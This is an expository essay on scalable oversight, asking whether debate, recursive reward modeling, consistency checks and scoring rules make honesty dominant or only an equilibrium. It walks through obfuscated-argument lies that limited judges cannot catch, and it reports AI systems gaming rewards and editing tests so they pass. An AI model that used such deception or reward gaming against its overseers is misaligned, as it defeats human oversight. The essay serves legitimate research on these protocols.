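# Is honesty a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium in scalable oversight protocols?

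## The protocols as games, and what dominance and equilibrium mean

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on questions people cannot judge directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adopts the usual model from earlier work, in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. Researchers design protocols for this situation, which are rules that determine which AI systems speak, who judges them, and how each system earns its reward in training. Researchers hope that a system that maximizes its reward under these rules will tell the truth.

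Whether a system does best by being honest can depend on what the other systems in the protocol do. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others do. If honesty is only part of an equilibrium, this is guaranteed only when the others are honest too. A developer who can show dominance doesn't need to assume anything about the other systems. An equilibrium can fail as soon as one system departs from it, and the same rules may have a second equilibrium in which every system lies.

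### Why judging AI takes AI help

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons why a person may be unable to evaluate what an AI system has produced, with examples of each. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. Its effects may also come late, as when introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

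*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a more ordinary case. An AI agent doing research in quantitative social science makes many small choices that its instructions don't cover. One unwritten requirement is that it should not calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then pick the most surprising one to analyze. It is hard to tell from the finished paper alone whether it did. Mistakes in supervision can also be harmful. In slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, AI systems often find cheats such as editing the tests so that they always pass. Li and colleagues cite evidence that some systems that learned to cheat this way later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

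An AI system is the obvious helper because it can read the whole code base and every intermediate result. But it is the same kind of system as the one being inspected, and its remarks may be as hard to check as the original work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a person can demonstrate the task. At the next, the person cannot perform the task but can recognize a good performance, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Beyond that, the person can recognize a flaw only after somebody points it out, and that criticism may itself have a flaw that somebody else has to point out, and so on. Each further level requires another helper, and each helper needs a reason to be truthful.

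### Four families of protocol

Debate is a contest between two AI systems before a human judge. In the version Irving and colleagues propose, both systems see a question, state their answers (which may coincide), and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Reward depends only on winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, one system proposes Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only a narrow point about passports, rather than compare everything about the two places. The standard baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and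 responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In recursive reward modeling, a reward model learns from a person's feedback what that person wants, then supplies the rewards used to train an agent. Leike and colleagues start with an agent whose work a person can evaluate unaided. After that, agent k − 1 helps the person evaluate agent k. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the helper summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and assesses the flow of the prose, and each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book. The person uses the helper's report to judge the novel. The procedure produces two rewards, one for the novel and one for the quality of the help.

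Consistency checks put related questions to a model and compare the answers. If a model answers yes to both "Is this bridge safe?" and "Is this bridge unsafe?", we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without inspecting the bridge. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a measurement. One of its criteria is whether a model's answer to a negated question means the same as its answer to the original. A second language model makes the comparison, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones on 240 examples from six benchmarks. A developer can turn the same comparison into a training signal by rewarding consistent answers. The reporter is then the model (or several copies of it), the judge is a rule or another model, and the reward depends on the relation between the answers.

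Prediction-based elicitation has the model state a probability and rewards it according to what happens afterwards. The reward comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best in expectation by stating its real belief. A common one is the Brier score, a loss equal to the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, its expected loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when r = p. A model that believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 if it says 0.7 and 0.25 if it says 0.9. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) sets this up as an "oversight game" in which the overseer also uses the stated confidence to decide whether the agent may act on its own, and the agent values that permission. When no outcome will ever be available to score against, a designer can use peer prediction,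 which rewards a reporter according to how its report relates to the reports of others.

### How a reward rule becomes a game

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, making rewarded behavior more frequent. The model adapts to the reward the developer built, which may differ from the one the developer intended. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed.

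With one model and a fixed reward rule, training is an optimization problem. If the reward also depends on a second model's output, each model's best behavior depends on the other's, and the developer has set up a game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) formalizes debate as such a game. A protocol consists of a verifier and a set of strategies for each debater. The verifier reads the exchange and gives the first debater a reward V between −1 and 1, and the second debater gets −V. A strategy specifies what a debater outputs in every situation, so a strategy set might be all the language models of a given size and architecture. By the paper's definition, the protocol succeeds if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game.

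When training is modeled as a game, a theorem about the game shows which behavior earns the most reward. To predict what a trained model does, one must also assume that training finds that behavior and that the model keeps to it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, discuss what an AI system's preferences are. One reading equates them with the rewards, but the rewards of modern systems come from several stages of training that interact in complicated ways, and what the finished system prefers is often opaque. Another reading treats "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behavior, meaning that the system's choices are stable enough for an observer to describe them as if the system were maximizing something. Leike and colleagues raise the separate difficulty that training may stall before it finds the behavior the reward favors.

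### Two small games

Suppose two AI systems both know whether a claim holds. Each reports either what it believes (labelled "true" in the tables below) or the opposite (labelled "false"). Neither sees the other's report before choosing its own. Each cell gives the first system's reward, then the second's.

In the agreement game, the overseer cannot check the claim and simply pays both systems 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise.

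| | Second: true | Second: false |
|---|---|---|
| First: true | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First: false | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first system earns 1 if it does the same as the second, whether that is telling the truth or lying, and 0 otherwise. Both telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both lying, since in either case neither system gains by changing its report alone. Both equilibria give the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor the honest one.

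In the contest, the overseer still does not know the answer beforehand but has a reliable judge who can tell which of two conflicting reports is honest. An honest system scores +1 against a liar, and the liar scores −1. If both systems are honest or both lie, each scores 0.

| | Second: true | Second: false |
|---|---|---|
| First: true | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| First: false | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Against an honest opponent, honesty earns 0 and lying earns −1. Against a liar, honesty earns +1 and lying earns 0. Honesty is better by exactly 1 in both columns, so the first system does not need to guess what the second will do. By symmetry, honesty is strictly dominant for both systems, and the only equilibrium is for both to tell the truth.

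The systems have the same knowledge and the same options in both games. Only the reward rule differs, and the contest includes a judge so that its rule can be applied. The contest assumes away most of the practical difficulty, since a judge who can always tell which of two debaters is honest would give an overseer most of what they could want.

### The grades of guarantee

Real protocols tend to fall between these two games, and game theory has names for the grades in between. Let s* be one player's honest strategy, s any other strategy of that player, t the strategies of all the other players together, and u(s, t) the player's expected reward. The grades differ in the inequality they require and, more importantly, in the order of their quantifiers, which determines whether one strategy must do well against all opponents or may depend on the opponent.

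| Guarantee | Condition | Order of quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance | u(s*, t) > u(s, t) | one s* for all t, compared with every s |
| Weak dominance | u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t), with > for at least one t for each s | one s* for all t, compared with every s |
| Approximate dominance | u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) − ε | one s* for all t, compared with every s |
| Security guarantee | u(s*, t) ≥ v | one s* for all t, no comparison with s |
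| Stackelberg equilibrium | the follower replies as well as it can, and the leader chooses with that reply in view | for each leader strategy, some reply |
| Nash equilibrium | u(s*, t*) ≥ u(s, t*), and likewise for the other players | one fixed t*, compared with every s |
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | the Nash inequality in expectation, given what each player privately knows | one fixed t* and fixed beliefs, compared with every s |
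| Every equilibrium honest | each Nash equilibrium consists of honest strategies | for all equilibria, honesty |

Used alone, "dominant" usually means only the inequality with ≥, and this weak dominance does not rule out dishonest equilibria. Under a third reward rule, each system earns 1 unless it lies while the other tells the truth, in which case it earns 0. An honest system always earns 1, so honesty is weakly dominant. But if both systems lie, both also earn 1 and neither gains by switching to the truth, so lying by both is an equilibrium. This happens because a liar loses its reward when contradicted, but the system that contradicts it earns nothing extra. Strict dominance rules out such equilibria, because honesty then earns a system more than lying does, whatever the other system does.

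Under approximate dominance, honesty may earn up to ε less reward than another strategy. Whether a given ε is small depends on how much a player could gain outside the game by lying, and on whether training can detect a difference of that size.

A security guarantee is a lower bound on one player's reward, and it does not show whether another strategy would have done better. It can even favor a strategy unrelated to the truth. In the agreement game, honesty guarantees only 0, because the other system may lie. Ignoring the claim and reporting the result of a coin toss has the best guarantee, an expected reward of 1/2, because it matches the other system's report with probability 1/2 whatever that system does.

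Brown-Cohen and colleagues use Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) sees it and replies. In rock, paper, scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all three. Similarly, a proof that every dishonest debater has some opponent who can defeat it doesn't show that one opponent can defeat them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the honest follower by repeatedly playing the leader against itself, which they can do only once the leader is fixed. Li and colleagues, whose own protocol is meant to avoid this dependence, call the Stackelberg condition technically much weaker than dominance and argue that training toward a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice. Dominance does imply the weaker condition, because a single strategy that works against all opponents also works against each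 one.

A Nash equilibrium compares strategies only against a single t*, the one the others are actually playing, and does not cover any other t. Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends the idea to players with private information, so it also depends on their beliefs. Suppose that in the agreement game neither system knows whether the claim holds. Each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and both initially consider the claim equally likely to be true or false. If the other system reports its signal honestly, an honest report matches it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a reversed report matches it with probability 0.32. Honesty is then a best reply to honesty. Now suppose both systems start out 90% sure that the claim is true. A system whose signal points to "false" still gives the claim a probability of 9/13, or about 69%, and expects the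 other system's signal to point to "true" with probability 8/13, or about 62%. Its best reply to an honest partner is therefore to report "true", against its own signal. Honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium, even though only the prior beliefs have changed and the payments and signals are the same.

The last row of the table is a condition on the whole set of equilibria. The reason for it comes from implementation theory, the study of how to write rules whose equilibria have good outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe a planner who asks three or more agents for the state of the world and disregards a single dissenting opinion. If all the agents tell the truth, none can change the outcome by dissenting, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. Telling the same lie is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. The literature that Maskin and Sjostrom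 survey therefore normally requires every equilibrium outcome to be good. An overseer who polls three copies of a model and accepts the majority answer has the same problem as the planner.

AI safety papers treat that requirement differently. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include a requirement on every equilibrium in their definition of success. Bergemann and colleagues call robust full implementation important but leave it for future work.

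Designers cannot always insist on dominance. Maskin and Sjostrom call it the most demanding requirement and report mainly negative results. The best-known result is that if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes, and honest voting is always a dominant strategy whatever preferences the voters have, then the rule makes one voter a dictator. When money simply adds to each agent's payoff, some payment schemes do make truth-telling dominant, but in general their payments do not sum to zero.

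It is unclear how far the negative results apply to AI training. The voting theorem allows for any preferences voters might have, whereas a developer chooses the AI system's rewards, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising a reward need not cost money. The developer therefore has much more freedom to shape incentives than an economist has with voters, but only to the extent that the system ends up pursuing the rewards the developer chose.

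### Why a sure win is a dominant strategy

Debates and similar protocols often end with one winner and one loser. In such a game, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a strategy that is certain to win against every opponent is weakly dominant.

In a game of this kind, a strategy's expected reward is its probability of winning, so u(s, t) ≤ 1 for every s and t. By assumption, u(s*, t) = 1 for every t, so u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every s and t, which makes s* dominant in the bare sense. The strict inequality in the table also requires each rival strategy s to lose with positive probability to at least one opponent. A rival that never loses ties with s* against every opponent, and then both are dominant in the bare sense.

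The argument tolerates small errors. If the honest strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every opponent, no alternative can beat it by more than δ, so it is approximately dominant with ε = δ. (If losing pays −1 in place of 0, the shortfall doubles to 2δ.)

Papers on debate often call honesty "dominant" after proving completeness (an honest player defending a true claim wins) and soundness (a player defending a false claim can be made to lose). Li and colleagues conclude from such a pair of results that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The size of δ matters here, because a single run of their protocol is guaranteed only a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false answer, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims could overturn a conclusion. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that chance is 1 in 64. At that rate, it takes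 about 293 independent runs to have a 99% chance of exposing the false answer at least once.

The proof covers only a player who can guarantee a win. A debater required to defend a false answer loses to a competent honest opponent whatever it says. Against a weak opponent, it may win by lying but will certainly lose by conceding, so honesty is not dominant for it. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem by letting both debaters give the same answer. Many experiments deliberately assign one debater the wrong answer, and in those the guarantee can apply to at most one debater.

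The cap on the reward also matters. If a judge gives a higher reward for a decisive win than for a narrow one, a strategy that always wins narrowly no longer gets the maximum, and a bolder, less truthful strategy might do better against some opponents.

Against an opponent who never notices lies, honesty and lying both earn 1. Honesty is still weakly dominant, but training against that opponent does not favor it over lying. Maskin and Sjostrom mention a related result by Cabrales and Ponti that evolutionary dynamics may lead to the wrong equilibrium when a mechanism relies on players to discard weakly dominated strategies.

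### What zero-sum games add

Debate is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains the other loses. That gives its equilibria a strength that equilibria in general do not have. The basic result is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x be a mixed strategy of the first player, meaning a set of probabilities over finitely many moves, let y be a mixed strategy of the second, and let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff. Then

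max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself if it must announce its strategy and let the second player respond. The right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to if the second player must announce its strategy instead. By the theorem, the two numbers are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

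*Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) uses an election campaign as an example. The first candidate campaigns on the economy or on society, the second on morality or on tax cuts, and the table shows the first candidate's payoff.

| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | −1 |
| Society | −2 | 1 |

If the first candidate announces a probability p of choosing the economy, its expected payoff is 5p − 2 against morality and 1 − 2p against tax cuts. The second candidate will pick the issue that gives the first the lower payoff, so the first does best by making the two payoffs equal, which gives p = 3/7 and a payoff of 1/7. If the second candidate has to announce instead, the same reasoning gives a probability of 2/7 for morality, and the first candidate can then get at most 1/7, so neither candidate is worse off for announcing first.

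For oversight, the important property of an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is its security guarantee: it yields at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives the argument. Let (x*, y*) be an equilibrium, and let u be the first player's payoff. The second player cannot gain by leaving y*, and its gain is the first player's loss, so u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every y. The opponent's mistakes therefore cannot lower the first player's payoff and may raise it. Osborne and Rubinstein also show that all equilibria of such a game have the same payoffs and that their strategies are interchangeable, so the players need not coordinate on one equilibrium.

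None of this holds outside zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a player any particular payoff once another player deviates. In the agreement game, an honest system gets a payoff of 1 in the honest equilibrium but 0 if the other system starts to lie. If the other system is playing its part of the dishonest equilibrium, it gets 0 too.

The guarantee in a zero-sum game is still weaker than dominance. Suppose the second candidate in Roth's example always campaigns on morality. The first candidate's equilibrium strategy still earns 1/7, but always campaigning on the economy would earn 3. A player training against a predictable opponent therefore has a strong reason to leave its equilibrium strategy and exploit the weakness. A debater would do the same by telling a lie that this particular opponent always misses.

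Zero-sum structure does help with training in another respect. Roth uses a learning rule called polynomial weights, in which a player assigns a weight to each of its n moves and lowers the weights of moves that have done badly. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the player's average payoff after T rounds is within 2√(ln n / T) of what the best single move in hindsight would have earned. With two moves and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.017. In a zero-sum game, this guarantees that the player's average payoff falls below the value of the game by no more than that gap, even if the player doesn't know the payoff table. Language models do not train by this rule, and nobody could list all the things a debater might say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to separate work on learning algorithms for debate-like games with exponentially large strategy spaces.

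The theorem by itself has nothing to say about honesty, since the value of a game may be as easy to reach by lying. A further condition brings honesty in. Take a win-or-lose debate on a fixed question in which the first debater wins for certain if it is honest, so that the value of the game to it is 1. Suppose also that for each dishonest strategy there is some opponent who beats it at least some of the time. Any mixed strategy that puts weight on a lie then earns less than 1 against the opponent who beats that lie. It fails to secure the value of the game, and so by the result of Osborne and Rubinstein it cannot be part of an equilibrium. Hence the first debater is honest in every equilibrium. (The second debater loses in all of them, and the argument leaves open what it says while losing.)

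The supposition about lies is that for each lie, some opponent can refute it, which is weaker than supposing that one opponent can refute every lie. In a zero-sum game where the honest side has a sure win, the weaker supposition is enough to make every equilibrium honest for the debater who answers the question. It is close to what Irving and colleagues call the central claim of debate, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." However, the refuting strategy must be one that the other AI system can carry out, and with limited computing power it may not be.

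## Debate between unlimited debaters, and what limited computing power changes

The first theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the honest side always has a winning strategy, and a weak judge can settle questions much harder than any it could answer alone. When the debaters' computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument whose flaw no opponent can find in a reasonable time.

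### The 2018 debate as a game tree

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debater Alice argues for yes, and Bob argues for no. They take turns making statements, and H's verdict at the end decides who wins.

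More turns let the same judge settle harder questions. With no statements at all, H has to work out the answer alone. If Alice may make one statement x, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, because Alice can supply the solution. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

(∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every"). Each further turn adds another quantifier. A very small debate might have these verdicts:

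| | Bob replies c | Bob replies d |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens with a | yes | no |
| Alice opens with b | yes | yes |

We can find the result under best play by working backward from the end. If Alice opens with a, Bob replies d and wins. If she opens with b, Bob loses whatever he says. Alice therefore opens with b, and the answer is yes. If the verdict for b followed by c were "no" instead, Bob could win every time by answering a with d and b with c. His winning strategy must specify a reply to each opening, because no single reply wins against both.

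The same backward reasoning works for any number of turns. Every debate has a winner, so exactly one debater has a winning strategy. If Alice has no statement that wins against every reply, Bob has a winning reply to each of her statements.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. Finding the winner of a debate is in PSPACE, because a computer can go through the possible lines of play one after another and keep only the current one in memory. Conversely, by a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns such that the answer is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H = 1. This gives the result of Irving and colleagues that, for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time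 judge so that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. The numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Each turn, she must state a count for each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
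|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is always false. If she had said six and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. The judge does four additions and checks one number. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 bits, but a debate over how many are prime needs only 100 splits.

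### What the winning strategy guarantees

With fixed sides, this sure win makes honesty weakly dominant for the debater on the true side. In the 2018 proposal, however, both debaters may choose the true answer, so the guarantee depends on how the judge scores identical answers. If a tie is worth 1/2 to each, an honest debater who can always defend the truth scores 1 against any false answer and 1/2 against a true one. But a skilled liar could score 1 against an opponent who gives the true answer and defends it badly, where an honest debater would score only 1/2. Honesty is therefore not dominant in this version. It still guarantees at least 1/2, which is the value of the game, so honesty by both debaters is an equilibrium.

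Even this guarantee holds only if the debaters have enough computing power to find their winning moves, the judge is right about the last claim in dispute, and there are enough turns to reach a claim the judge can check. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true count for every range he considers. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, which is infeasible for 1,000 bits.

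In an experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", honesty had a clear advantage before a fallible judge but did not always win. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a neural network that could identify the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and both chose pixels by searching extensively through possible moves. The honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% if any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

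If a debate has too few turns, a losing debater can stall. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater claim that the question will take too long to resolve, and then prove it by holding out until the turns run out. They also warn that pleading ignorance could become the best strategy on every question.

### When the most persuasive answer is false

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model, "feature debate", that lets us calculate what happens when the turns run out. A world is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, …, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function f of them, which also lies between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole world. They announce answers a₁ and a₂ simultaneously, then take turns revealing features, one each per round, for N rounds. They cannot misstate a feature, since the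 judge could check it.

The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each world is, updates them on the revealed features, and ends with an expected value b for f. (The judge makes no allowance for the debaters' choosing which features to reveal.) The first debater's reward is

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of this. Each therefore wants its own answer to be close to the judge's final belief and the opponent's to be far from it.

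In the simplest case, the best arguments on both sides bring the judge to the same conclusion b, whoever speaks first. The first debater cannot affect |b − a₂|, so its best answer is b, whatever the opponent answers. If the order of speaking matters, an interval of answers replaces b. Kovařík and Carey define a successful debate in terms of Nash equilibria, but their proof establishes a stronger property: if both sides then argue optimally, giving the most persuasive answer is dominant, whether or not that answer is true.

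Honesty is a dominant strategy when f depends on at most N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help, so the judge reaches the correct value.

Here is an example where it is false. Suppose f depends on ten features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and f is 1 only if all ten are 1. All ten are in fact 1, so the true answer is 1. With three rounds, a debater arguing for 1 can reveal three of these features, while the opponent reveals features that don't affect f. The judge then assigns a probability of 1/2⁷, or 1/128, to the other seven all being 1. The dominant answer is therefore 1/128, and a debater who truthfully answers 1 against it loses almost the maximum possible.

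Too few rounds can also mislead the judge when each feature is an independent piece of evidence, a case that Kovařík and Carey consider relatively favorable. The judge then adds up the strength of the evidence in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50%. If one side has a single strong point worth 2 and the other has thirty weak points worth 0.2 each, all the evidence together comes to 6 − 2 = 4, a 98% probability that the second side is right. After five rounds, the judge has heard only five of the weak points, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and the probability is 27%. After thirty rounds, the judge would reach 98%.

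These failures depend partly on what the debaters may say. In the 2018 protocol, Alice could ask Bob which of the ten features is 0, and the judge would need to check only that one. Feature debate doesn't allow such questions, and Kovařík and Carey consider allowing broader claims of this kind an especially promising extension. They also suggest reversing the order of speaking as a practical test. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

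### Lies whose flaw nobody can find

Limited computing power causes a failure that more rounds or richer language would not fix. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems that the judges found hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

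Their illustration uses prime numbers. Computers can quickly show that a large number is composite without finding its factors. For example, if a number N greater than 2 is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 cannot be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. Finding the factors of a very large number is much harder.

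In one example, Alice claims that a huge composite number is prime. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the liar picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post, describes a version with many intervals. Alice divides the possible factors into, say, 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, at most two of these claims are false. Bob knows that Alice is lying, but he has to choose an interval to challenge. If he picks at random, his chance of exposing her is at most 1 in 500.

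The example works only if factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that it is, but researchers still believe it is hard for ordinary computers, even after the recent advances by AI. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI to factor an 896-bit number in September 2026, but that 2,048-bit numbers remain out of reach. Rumors of a much faster method followed in November, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that the result Anthropic was about to publish was a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems on structured lattices.

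With the intervals in place, we can say exactly which part of the 2018 argument fails. Let x be Alice's list of false claims and y the interval that Bob challenges. Two statements about Bob look alike:

- For every x, there is a y with which Bob wins.
- There is a fast procedure B such that, for every x, Bob wins with y = B(x).

For an unlimited Bob there is no practical difference, since he can search for a winning y once he has seen x. A limited Bob needs the fast procedure. If he had one, he could use it to factor the number, by asking which half of a range contains a factor, then which half of that half, and so on. For a 2,048-bit number this takes only about a thousand halvings. So if factoring is hard, no such procedure exists, although a winning challenge always does. (For any one number, a procedure with the factors already written into it would win, but training would have to find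 those factors first.)

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they could not tell apart from honest ones. They also describe a general way for a liar to defend a false claim F. The liar chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The liar can then split each of them again, with a fresh statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 small claims is false, and a random check will almost certainly miss it.

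A stricter judge does not guarantee that honesty wins. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent cannot point to an error, obfuscated lies win. If the judge rejects a long argument whenever the opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere, a liar can defeat long arguments that are true.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. These are problems whose answers have a proof of polynomial length that a fast algorithm, using some randomness, can check. Computer scientists generally believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. Experts are also justified in believing many things without being able to write out a proof that a layperson could check step by step.

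### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a successful protocol as one in which the honest strategy runs in polynomial time and still wins against opponents with unlimited computing power. They call the protocol doubly efficient because the judge must also need very little time and very few human judgments.

They model the task as a program of T steps, some of which call for a human judgment. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. In this program, the AI system searches for studies, discards those with clear methodological flaws, and analyzes the rest. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgment, and the debaters have to predict what a person would say.

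In the basic protocol, Alice writes out a complete record of the computation. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, consulting a person at most once, and decides for Alice if the step is correct and for Bob otherwise.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step in her record must be wrong. Bob can find it by going through the computation himself, which takes about as much work as doing the task. If every step is correct, Bob has no error to name, however much computing power he has. The honest side therefore always wins. Its work grows only as T log T, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the record is.

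Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this result as completeness and soundness. As long as human judgments are consistent, it also makes honesty weakly dominant for the debater on the true side, because the same efficient strategy wins against every opponent.

The protocol blocks the lie about prime numbers because "there is no factor in this interval" is not a step a person can check. Alice would have to write out the work behind it, such as a trial division for every candidate in the interval, and nobody could finish writing that out for a huge number.

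People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a judgment as random, with some fixed probability of "yes". Alice states this probability at each step, such as a 3/4 chance that a reviewer would find a study flawed. Each debater then supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine whether the step is a yes or a no. As long as one of the numbers is truly random, neither debater can steer the result. This addresses a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. In their protocol for simulating a random process, Alice could choose the random events so that each step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely.

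Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability Alice gave. The judge then puts the question to human raters and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's probability.

With random judgments, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, so in a single run honesty is only approximately dominant. Another strategy might raise the probability of winning by as much as 2/5. Deciding by the majority of about 135 independent runs reduces that possible gain to about 1/100. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how far a small change in the judgments can shift the final answer. The method saves human effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

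These guarantees require someone to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover problems where Alice must find a solution and then justify it, as long as a person could in principle check the entire justification. This takes debate roughly as far as Barnes and Christiano thought limited debaters could go, with very little human effort. The guarantees do not cover what a model knows only through patterns learned from large amounts of data, if the written argument for it is too long to produce.

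*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an obvious way to shorten the argument, which brings back the original problem. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 10,000 steps, but each takes another 10,000 steps to justify to a person, for a full argument of 100 million steps. Alice could instead write out only her own 10,000 steps and justify only the one Bob challenges, for a total of 20,000. But she can make one of her 10,000 steps false in such a way that neither debater knows which it is, so Bob again doesn't know where to challenge.

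The post proposes that Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions her argument relies on. In the prime-number example, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch a copy that claims to know and gets it wrong. But the test questions must look like the real ones and have known answers, and such questions are too hard to produce for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues try to avoid the full written argument in other ways, and both need further assumptions about the arguments.

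## Two debate protocols for limited debaters and the guarantees they prove

Two newer protocols let an honest debater defeat a false argument without finding the flaw in it. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system makes an argument and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. In fractional block sensitivity (FBS) debate, the second system checks parts of the argument at random. Neither protocol requires anyone to write out the full argument. In exchange, both accept only arguments that still hold if a few of their parts are wrong, so they reject some true claims.

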